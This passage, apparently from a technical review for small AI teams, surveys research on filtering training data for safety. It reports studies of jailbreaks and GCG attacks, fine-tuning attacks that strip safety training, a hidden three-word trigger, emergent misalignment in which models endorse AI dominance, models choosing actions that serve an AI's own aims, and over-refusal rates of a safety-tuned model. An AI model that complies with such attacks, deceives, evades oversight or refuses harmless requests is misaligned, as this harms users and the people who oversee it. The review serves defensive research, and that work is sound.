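The model trained on 4chan data was initially more toxic than the model trained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. The advantage was small for ordinary fine-tuning and large for steering and preference training. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so weak steering is the more useful comparison. The benefit under steering shrank when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%.

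These results are too limited to be the basis for a filtering policy. C4 itself contains some toxic pages, as Mendu and colleagues found, so the experiment compares some toxic text with a lot of it and never tests complete removal. Li and colleagues also used jailbreaks on steered models, and the attacks succeeded 46% of the time without 4chan data and 38.5% with it. With 200 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Still, the experiment undermines the assumption that reducing toxic text in pretraining always makes the final model less toxic. The first row is the relevant one for a team that releases a model straight after pretraining, and filtering gives the better result there.

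### Compliance with harmful requests

Maini and colleagues used their classifier to build training sets for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored each document from 0 to 5 with both the classifier and a prompted language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and kept the higher score. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

Maini and colleagues' full recipe changed much more than it removed. After pretraining, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model trained with the full recipe. Fine-tuning on examples of refusal brought both rates close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, and the difference between the models returned. They used this last stage to compare the parts of the recipe.

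| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags on harmful text | About 8% |

Removal alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, the filter was extreme. It kept only documents with a score of 0, and a score of 1 covers mild profanity. The same rule would discard more than a fifth of the documents in the Dolma 3 corpus. The experiment doesn't show the effect of removing only the worst material.

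### Writing about AI systems

Tice and colleagues provide the best evidence that removing text can change how a model tends to behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline. For the filtered model, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. They trained other models on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total.

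The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers one acceptable action and one that would serve an AI with aims of its own. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from the articles, so the textbook questions test whether the effect spreads to other scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the unacceptable action. The last column is for models after fine-tuning and preference training, prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

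| Pretraining data | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Filtered, with good examples throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |

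Filtering reduced bad choices by 14 points before the later training and by about 6 points after it. Some of the 14-point difference may be an artifact. The unfiltered model had the strongest habit of picking whichever answer came first, and this habit pulls a score toward 50% because Tice and colleagues averaged over both answer orders. They also trained each model only once. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave and was answering closer to random.

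Adding good examples to the data helped far more than filtering, and filtering added little once those examples were included. With no system prompt, the model trained with both did slightly worse after the later training than the model trained with good examples but no filtering (16% versus 13%).

The effect of bad examples depended on when they appeared in training. When they were spread throughout training, the final model behaved better than the baseline, similar to what Li and colleagues found with 4chan data. When they appeared only in midtraining, as 1% of the text, they did harm that later training did not undo. This matters to a team that continues training someone else's model, because it can only add data late in training. These documents were written to match the test scenarios, so a few stray science-fiction stories would presumably do much less, but a large collection of them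 deserves a closer look.

The test is also very different from real conduct, because the models only chose between two written options and never had to carry out a plan. OLMo 2 7B, a public model of similar size, chose the bad action only 8% of the time under the same prompt, without the added documents. Good general training may therefore achieve much of what a special dataset does.

### Knowledge and propensity again

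O'Brien and colleagues tried to explain why filtering worked for biology but gave disappointing results for toxicity. They propose that seeing harmful text helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. When they tested Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several examples of bad answers also worked against the filtered models.

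Later results only partly support this hypothesis. Tice and colleagues, who include O'Brien, shifted a propensity by removing text, so a strict version of the hypothesis is wrong. A weaker version, that removal is a poor tool for propensities compared with the alternatives, has held up well. Minder and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the documents that the SafeLM classifier had scored 3 or higher, and it ranked moral values in much the same way as a model of the same size trained on everything. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens filtered out responded better to refusal training on medical questions than an unfiltered model did, so a model doesn't always need to know a subject to decline to discuss it.

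How well filtering works may depend more on how widely the relevant text is spread than on whether the target is knowledge or a propensity. Rudeness appears throughout the training data, but a model probably learns how AI assistants behave from a narrower set of texts, which would explain why a blocklist had some effect there. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could remove text about several propensities, some from concentrated sources and some from scattered ones, and compare the effects.

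### Rewriting, tagging and adding examples

Several alternatives to deletion are more forgiving of wrong labels.

Rewriting a page keeps its subject but changes how it is presented. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B turn risky pages into lessons, podcasts and conversations that explain the danger or the history. In one example, the model turned the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a parent's explanation of racism to a child. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless page, the model being trained still learns from a version of it, though the rewrite may lose details or add mistakes. Rewriting is unsuitable for a knowledge filter because it preserves the information the filter is meant to remove.

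Tagging marks the text without otherwise changing it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random points in harmful documents, equal to 5% of the text's length. The model learns to associate the marker with unsafe material, and the developer can then steer it away from any continuation that makes the marker likely. When they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% when it had been there from the start. A team working from an existing model therefore can't expect the full benefit.

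These methods may make models too cautious. Maini and colleagues found no increase in unnecessary refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. Using other tests, Minder and colleagues found that the SafeLM model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while their own models of the same size refused 13.6% to 17.2%. When they applied their own fine-tuning to SafeLM's base model, these refusals fell to 17.3% and jailbreaks succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's resistance to attack may therefore have come from refusing too readily.

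Adding good examples requires no labels for the existing corpus, which makes it the easiest option for a team without curators. It can also be done late in training. Tice and colleagues trained their finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. After fine-tuning and preference training, this model chose the bad action 9% of the time, as rarely as the model that had seen ten times as many good examples throughout training. At the speed of their full runs, a billion tokens takes fewer than 40 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues have released about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, so other teams don't have to write their own.

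Choosing the examples still requires judgment. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. They suggest this is because most of the text in a story is plot and scenery. The targeted documents also resembled the test more closely, which may account for much of the difference. Training on good examples also lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

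### Attaching reflections

In a method published in August 2026, Minder and colleagues keep the harmful documents and add a comment to each. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for the assistant they wanted. They selected every document that the SafeLM classifier scored 3 or higher, plus a random sample of harmless documents with the same number of tokens. This came to 51.4 million documents, or about 10% of the corpus. They then had a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read each document up to a random point and write a short first-person reaction based on the constitution. The reactions averaged 53 tokens and increased the training text by only about 0.55%.

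A marker before each reflection separates the assistant's voice from the rest of the document. After pretraining, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same voice. They intended fine-tuning to draw out a character the model had already learned rather than create a new one.

They compared models that saw reflections throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, in both, or not at all. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, reflections from the beginning produced the following results:

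- **Principles:** The model followed the constitution more closely than the baselines or the model with reflections in midtraining only.
- **Moral dilemmas:** It chose the risky action about 18 points less often than the ordinary model in scenarios the training had not targeted. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the difference was about 2 points.
- **Jailbreaks:** It resisted them better than the baselines, although reflections in midtraining alone did at least as well.

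The second result seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' success with late examples, but the two studies used different training data. Tice and colleagues' documents described the kind of decision they tested, whereas Minder and colleagues added comments to ordinary web pages and tested on a different kind of dilemma. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations without changing how it weighs values in new ones. That would be discouraging for small teams, since most of them cannot train a model from scratch.

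Deletion and reflection also appear to work poorly together. In one version of the smaller experiment, the model learned the reflections but not the harmful documents around them, and it followed the constitution hardly better than an ordinary model. Reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents were less effective than reflections on both.

The method's benefit in moral dilemmas depended on fine-tuning data written in a matching voice. Changing the format of the conversation, or suppressing the internal signal for refusal, eliminated the resistance to jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of direct attacks from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, though mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented this. The constitution test and the dilemmas measured which answer was most probable under each model, because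 models this small often hedge when they write freely.

### Telling depiction from endorsement

A word list can identify a document's subject but not its attitude toward that subject. For example, Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed any document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "transformer", so it presumably also removed pages about electrical transformers. It also removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous", anywhere in the text. A long document can easily meet that condition by accident.

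The documents it removed included a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. Tice and colleagues built the list to catch all 230 of their labeled examples of machines or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. They adjusted the list on those same examples, so its perfect recall on them is not an estimate of its recall on other documents. They don't report the list's precision, and they consider it unsuitable for a production model.

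Trained classifiers do better than word lists, but still not well enough. HarmFormer has a separate label for neutral discussion, yet its precision on hate and violence is only 59%. Writing about AI may be even harder to judge. Tice and colleagues' good examples often show an AI that considers deceiving someone and decides against it. These documents use nearly all the same words as ones where the AI goes ahead with the deception, so a word-based filter would delete the text that helped most along with the text that did harm.

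A language model that reads the whole document has a better chance of telling good documents from bad ones, and this is easy to test. Tice and colleagues wrote both good and bad documents for each of 2,671 scenarios, so a team can check the model against thousands of matched pairs with known labels. A model that can't tell the documents in a pair apart is responding to their topic rather than their attitude. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because attitudes are less plain in real essays and novels than in synthetic documents.

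### Fiction, news and safety research

The author's attitude doesn't settle what to remove. A novel that condemns a murderous computer may still teach a model that computers in the model's position murder people. One useful difference from virology is that a layperson can usually tell how the machine in a story behaves. But neither a layperson nor an expert can tell by reading how the story will affect a model, so a team has to run experiments to find out.

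The case for removal is weakest for fiction. Tice and colleagues removed fiction about AI along with news, research and all other text on the subject, so their result doesn't show that the fiction was responsible. Stories about well-behaved machines had little effect in their tests, which gives some reason to doubt that stories about misbehaving ones have much. Removing fiction also reduces what a general model learns about literature and film. A reasonable default is to keep published fiction in a large corpus but leave out any concentrated collection of rogue-AI stories that the team would otherwise add near the end of training.

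News of AI incidents is mostly factual, and users will ask about it. A model whose training data never mentions that AI systems sometimes deceive their users can't warn people about it and may falsely reassure them. If a team worries that the model will imitate the behavior in these reports, it can add to them a reflection or an account of what the system should have done. A legal or medical assistant could do without most of this news, but no one has measured much benefit from removing it.

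Safety research is the hardest case for filtering. It describes misbehavior in detail in order to prevent it, and some of it explains how developers test and monitor their models. A model needs this material to help with safety work, so Tice and colleagues' blocklist, which removed any document that named one of 29 safety organizations, would leave a model nearly useless for that work. But a badly behaved model could use the same research to avoid detection. Tice and colleagues think selective filtering may still be worthwhile here, even though good examples improved behavior more overall, because the concern is partly about what a model knows.

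A team building a narrow product can leave out research on oversight with little effect on its users. For a general assistant, it could keep the broad discussion of risks and aims and remove detailed descriptions of particular safeguards. Researchers who need those details could probably supply them in the prompt, since O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for biology could still use a passage given to them there. A badly behaved model could use such a passage too, so this filtering protects only partially. Someone who works on oversight should decide which descriptions are detailed enough to matter, since a newcomer is likely to remove too much in some places and too little in others.

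## Filtering fine-tuning data

Most small teams take a model that someone else trained and fine-tune it on a few thousand to a million examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the model should learn to give. Filtering these examples cannot remove what the model already knows, but the team controls all the data it adds.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to avoid several problems of pretraining. At the prices given earlier, the team can afford to have a language model read every example, so it needs no blocklist or distilled classifier. The team can also afford to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data and compare them.

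Filtering fine-tuning data adds a difficulty because the starting model has usually had safety training, which fine-tuning can damage even when no example contains anything harmful. A labeler that looks for harmful content will then miss the examples responsible.

### Harmless examples that weaken safety training

In an early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 forbidden uses, and had GPT-4 rate models' answers for harmfulness. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst rating on 31.8% of the requests. The rate for the unmodified model was 1.8%, but it was tested with a different system prompt, which may account for part of the gap.

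Deliberate attacks did more damage. Ten examples that trained the model to put obedience first raised the rate to 87.3%, although none contained toxic text. Neither GPT-4 nor any moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried flagged these examples. In another attack, which used 100 examples with openly harmful answers, GPT-4 flagged all of them, while OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 21%. A strong labeler is therefore well worth using for explicit harm, but it can miss harmful training examples that contain no toxic text.

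Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched for them by comparing gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to the model. They scored each example *z* as follows:

score(z) = g(z) · g(harm) − g(z) · g(safe)

g(z) is the example's gradient, g(harm) is the average gradient of ten harmful answers, and g(safe) is the average for safe answers to the same requests. A high score means training on the example would push the model toward complying and away from refusing.

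He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples, and it then complied with 66.5% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples and 65.8% after 100 openly harmful ones. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. When the score did not subtract the second term, the lowest-scoring examples did as much damage as the highest-scoring ones.

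*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it depends on a small share of the parameters. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning on ordinary data, but that its internal activity had shifted toward compliance. This shift makes sense if the assistant in the training data answers every request, because the model then only practices answering.

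### Narrow bad data and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such a model can endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny in conversations unrelated to programming.

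*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The model may be learning that the assistant is the kind of character that harms people who trust it. Other teams have since produced the effect with bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets reported to cause it.

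A competent labeler could catch much of this data. A doctor, for example, would recognize dangerous medical advice, but a general safety filter might not. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a test of whether misalignment can be predicted from training data. The test uses ten narrow datasets of 1,000 bad examples each, all chosen because a safety monitor had failed to catch them.

Fine-tuning data may not need malicious content to cause misalignment. A second 2026 paper titled *Position*, which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers to open-ended questions, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in another team's experiment with insecure code. Either harmless but unusual data can cause real misalignment, or the usual test also counts merely odd answers as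 misaligned.

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on bad answers from one of 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), then tested it on all 12 for misalignment. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A team that trains a medical tutor should therefore test tutoring in other subjects as well as other kinds of medical question. Further training on good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero.

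### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Many fine-tuning datasets contain answers that another language model wrote. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from the "teacher" that wrote its training data, even though the data seems unrelated to the trait. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

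Content filters do little against this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight more tasks even after removing references to the trait with word rules and with GPT-4.1. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned the teacher's preferences from its faithful paraphrases of other text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

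Traits are known to transfer only under fairly narrow conditions. Most successful transfers have been between copies of the same model, and results between different models are mixed. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found one model, Ministral, that did not show it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an argument that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. It also cites a finding that ordinary prose can carry traits between different kinds of model. A team that fine-tunes on answers from an unrelated model is probably safer, but it can't rule the effect out.

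Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tried to find the responsible examples from their gradients instead of their content. Removing whole examples worked for only some combinations of model and animal, and on OLMo 3 7B it had almost no effect for most animals. Ignoring selected tokens during training worked better. The best method overall identified tokens on which teachers with different traits would have disagreed, but it requires those other teachers, which a team with a downloaded dataset doesn't have.

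The more practical defense is to record which model wrote each example and to test that model for bad behavior. Askin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their experiments, a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it, so there was no teacher-written text to filter.

### Filtering Tulu 3 by gradient

Reddy and colleagues turned the gradient method into a filter for a large dataset, Tulu 3, which has 939,343 examples of conversation, mathematics, code and safety training. Their method works as follows:

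1. Compute the gradient that each example would produce in a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, looking only at the last four of its repeated blocks of layers.
2. Compress the gradient to 64 numbers for each layer.
3. Do the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and group these into clusters.
4. Score every Tulu example by its similarity to the nearest cluster, and remove the highest-scoring 20%.

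They compared this with three other ways of removing 20%: at random, with He and colleagues' method, and with a Qwen 3 8B judge that scored each example's content from 0 to 5. They then fine-tuned four models on each version of the data and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

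| Examples removed | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| He and colleagues' method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| New gradient method | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The new method did best on every model. The paper's reported reduction of "up to 22%" is the relative fall for Qwen, or 10.7 percentage points. A second attack spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The improvement there was 3 to 7 points, and more than a third of attacks still succeeded. Scores for general ability stayed about the same. Reddy and colleagues don't report how often the attacks worked before any fine-tuning, so the experiment compares datasets but doesn't measure how much safety the models lost.

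The comparison is unfair to the judge. When many examples had the same score, Reddy and colleagues chose among them at random to reach 20%. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three mathematics subsets and a coding subset. Such similar shares would be expected if nearly all of these examples had scored 0 and the random draw had removed some of them. If so, only about 5% of Tulu scored above 0, and nearly three quarters of the examples that the judge "removed" were a random sample of harmless ones.

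Results at other removal rates fit this explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 10% of the data with the judge lowered the success rate from 38.0% to 35.0%, close to the gradient method's 33.7%. At 20%, the judge was no better than not filtering, while the gradient method reached its best result. At 40%, neither method beat the unfiltered data. A team using a judge should therefore remove only the examples it flags, rather than a fixed percentage of the data.

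Both filters also removed many safety examples. The judge removed 33% of WildJailbreak, a subset that includes refusals of harmful requests, and the gradient method removed 39%. A judge that reads the request together with the answer can easily penalize a good refusal because the request was harmful. The team should tell its labeler to assess the assistant's conduct, and should count how many refusals the filter removes.

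Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight H100 chips, which costs roughly $24 at $3 per chip-hour. Finding a programmer who can extract and compress gradients from a model is harder than paying for the chips. A team that trains on Tulu, or on the public datasets Tulu draws from, can avoid this work because Reddy and colleagues have released the filtered dataset and a web page for choosing other removal rates.

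The method is less promising against emergent misalignment. In models already fine-tuned on insecure code, gradients ranked an insecure example above a secure one 86.5% of the time for Mistral and 60.4% for Qwen. Before that fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gradients may help explain misbehavior after a bad training run, but in this test filtering with them beforehand could not have prevented it.

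### Filtering by the model's internal activity

DataShield, published in June 2026, avoids gradients and looks instead at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads text. It has four steps:

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. Average the model's activations over each kind of answer, and subtract the refusing average from the complying one. The result is a "compliance direction".
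2. Find the layer of the model where the two kinds of answer are easiest to separate.
3. For each training example, measure how much further the supplied answer lies along the compliance direction than the model's own answer would. To save time, the method estimates the model's own answer from its activations at the end of the prompt.
4. Remove the 20% of examples with the largest shift.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly. Of the other methods, GradSafe also uses gradients, SEAL trains a separate model to rank examples, and LARF uses activations in a different way. The table shows the percentage of direct harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark that succeeded, and the time each method took to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples on 48-gigabyte L40 chips.

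| Filter | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | Ranking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 11.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 | |
| No filter | 61.8 | 80.5 | 61.8 | |
| GradSafe | 58.3 | 78.8 | 59.8 | 6.5 hours |
| He and colleagues' method | 52.0 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 3.5 hours |
| SEAL | 42.5 | 53.8 | 43.8 | 40 hours (two chips) |
| LARF | 39.5 | 50.3 | 34.8 | 10 minutes |
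| DataShield | 32.5 | 47.0 | 26.8 | 30 minutes |

Filtering reduced the damage from fine-tuning but did not prevent it. Even with DataShield, which gave the lowest compliance rates, the fine-tuned models complied about three to four times as often as the originals.

The smaller differences in these results may not be reliable, because Zhang and colleagues give no error margins and did not include a run in this test with 20% of the data removed at random. Some results also look like copying errors. With GradSafe, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have identical scores on all three safety benchmarks after training on Dolly, and Llama 3's scores with He and colleagues' method match Qwen2.5's scores with no filter. The table above leaves out those two combinations.

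In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly with a content classifier, Llama Guard 3, and fine-tuned Llama 3 on 1,000 examples from each end of the ranking. The success rate for harmful requests was 82.5% after training on the examples ranked most unsafe, 66.8% after those ranked safest, and 37.0% after 1,000 random examples. With DataShield's ranking, the rates were 91.0% for the unsafe end and 2.0% for the safe end. Llama Guard 3 can find damaging examples, but a safe rating from it is weak evidence that an example is safe to train on.

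The examples DataShield ranked safest were mostly short, closed tasks, such as classifying a statement or extracting a fact from a passage. The riskiest were open-ended questions with long answers. Reddy and colleagues found a different pattern in Tulu. Their filter favored direct answers, and in six of 11 major subsets the examples it removed were clearly shorter than the rest. So a simple rule about length or format won't replace these methods. Filtering with DataShield may also remove the open-ended answers that a team most wants its assistant to learn, an effect Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

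DataShield needs one rented chip, the model's weights and a programmer who can read activations. The code is public, so running it takes less skill than writing it would. A team that fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service can't use DataShield, but it can still use a labeler, check who wrote the data, and test the finished model.

### Preference datasets that rarely contrast safe with unsafe

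Public safety datasets can also cause problems if a team misreads their labels. In preference training, each example has a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. Direct Preference Optimization, a common method, makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A team that wants a safer model might understandably misread "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as unsafe.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked this assumption in two widely used datasets. They had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as safe or unsafe and kept only pairs in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one was unsafe.

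| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF (single-turn part) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 43,452 | 49,388 | 92,840 |
| Chosen answer unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% | |
| Rejected answer safe | 2.1% | 87.2% | |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) | 10,931 (11.8%) |

The cause is mostly a misunderstanding of the labels. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks the safer of two answers, which can still be harmful. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" often marks the less helpful answer, such as a polite refusal to give a user a senator's home address.

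At most 2.1% of the preference pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.6% of those in HH-RLHF are truly inverted, with an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one, according to counts by Kumar and colleagues. They nevertheless describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs both answers are harmful, and in most HH-RLHF pairs both are safe, so preference training on these pairs may teach little about refusing. Using the chosen answers from PKU-SafeRLHF as ordinary fine-tuning examples would be a worse mistake, since more than four in five of them are harmful.

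The cleaned set probably still contains errors. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with human labels on 200 answers from their trained models, including 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had labelled safe. It agreed with people on 93% of the 200, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it had labelled safe. If 13% of the answers it labelled safe in the datasets were also harmful, about 1,400 of the 10,931 kept pairs would have a harmful chosen answer. The share could be higher in PKU-SafeRLHF, where harmful answers are so common.

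A team can avoid the problem by reading the dataset's documentation and then 50 random pairs before training. PKU-SafeRLHF also labels individual answers as safe or unsafe, and Reddy and colleagues used those labels to select their unsafe examples.

### A safety test before and after training

Since no filter catches everything, the team should test its model before and after fine-tuning. It should use the same system prompt and settings both times, and ideally also test a version trained on the unfiltered data. A basic test has four parts:

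- **Harmful requests:** Put several hundred to each model and have a language model judge the answers. HEx-PHI, a benchmark based on Qi and colleagues' work, covers a range of forbidden uses.
- **Harmless requests that sound harmful:** XSTest is a public set of these. A model that refuses everything would pass the first part and be useless.
- **Open-ended questions:** The second *Position* paper used eight questions from Betley and colleagues and collected 150 answers to each. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.
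- **The product's own task:** Include requests that call for the same kind of answer as the training data but on other subjects, because misalignment spreads most easily that way.

With 330 harmful requests, a rise in compliance from 5% to 10% would stand out clearly, but a rise from 5% to 7% could be chance. Results also vary between training runs. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the standard deviation was 8.6 points across five runs with random Alpaca examples. The team should train at least three times if it has the resources. A person should also read some of the answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

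If the model has become less safe, the team can add examples of refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 examples did no better. A lower learning rate or a larger batch size may also help, since Qi and colleagues found more damage with high learning rates and small batches. These repairs require less skill than gradient filtering, so most small teams should try them first.

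The test would miss behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, because a team that downloads data from strangers wouldn't know which trigger to test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples in which three nonsense words followed each request, plus 100 ordinary safety examples. The model's answers to harmful requests received the worst rating 4.2% of the time without the three words, which would look acceptable, and 63.3% of the time with them.

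It would also miss a trait that nobody thought to ask about. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so even a team that knows the teacher's quirks may ask about the wrong trait. Testing with plain requests also reveals little about how the model responds to jailbreaks, to harmful requests in other languages, or over a long task with tools. A team that gives its model tools should also test it on long tasks that use them.

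## Getting expertise from released tools, outside experts and AI assistants

A team without specialists can download tools that specialists helped to build, copy the published practice of larger developers, ask an outside expert to check its work, or use a general AI assistant instead of an expert. Each option provides only part of the judgment that filtering needs.

### Released filters and corpora

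O'Brien and colleagues made the fullest release for hazardous biology. They published their filtering and evaluation code, the prompts they gave to Llama, their models, and both training corpora in unfiltered form. As a precaution, they withheld the filtered pretraining text, because anyone could have found the hazardous documents by comparing it with the unfiltered corpora.

O'Brien and colleagues' list of downloads includes no trained classifier, so another team would have to apply for access to the WMDP papers and train its own. The computing should be cheap. Preparing the training data with Llama models and training the classifier took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. At the speed the project's chips reached in pretraining, that is about 90 H100-hours, or less than $300 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The real cost could be several times higher because generating text uses chips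 less efficiently than pretraining does.

A team that rebuilt the filter would get the WMDP team's decisions about which papers were hazardous, but not the reasons for them. It could apply those decisions to similar English-language documents, but would have no basis for extending them to chemistry or for deciding which virology documents to keep when training a hospital assistant. Withholding the filtered data has limited effect, since anyone with the WMDP papers could recover roughly the same documents from the public corpora.

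Published reuse of the project has mostly involved its models. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP forget set. It then estimated how much each token had helped the model answer WMDP-Bio questions. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, while leaving out a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The expert judgment came from the questions, and the influence estimates located the relevant text. A team with good test questions but few labeled documents might use the same approach, although it would first have to train a model on the hazardous text.

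Other releases fit a small team's needs less well. *BioSafe-Guard* is a biosecurity classifier with 340 million parameters that flags requests to design a toxin. It is unlikely to work as a document filter because it reads only the first 512 tokens of a prompt, and a paper about toxins doesn't request anything. *LittleCurriculum Filter* selects text suitable for young schoolchildren, but it shows how convenient a packaged filter could be. Users can download its code, two trained classifiers and word lists, then filter a file with a few commands.

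| Release | Terms | Purpose | What a filtering team must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter from O'Brien and colleagues | Public code; WMDP papers by application | Finding hazardous biology in English documents | A trained classifier and a check on its own corpus |
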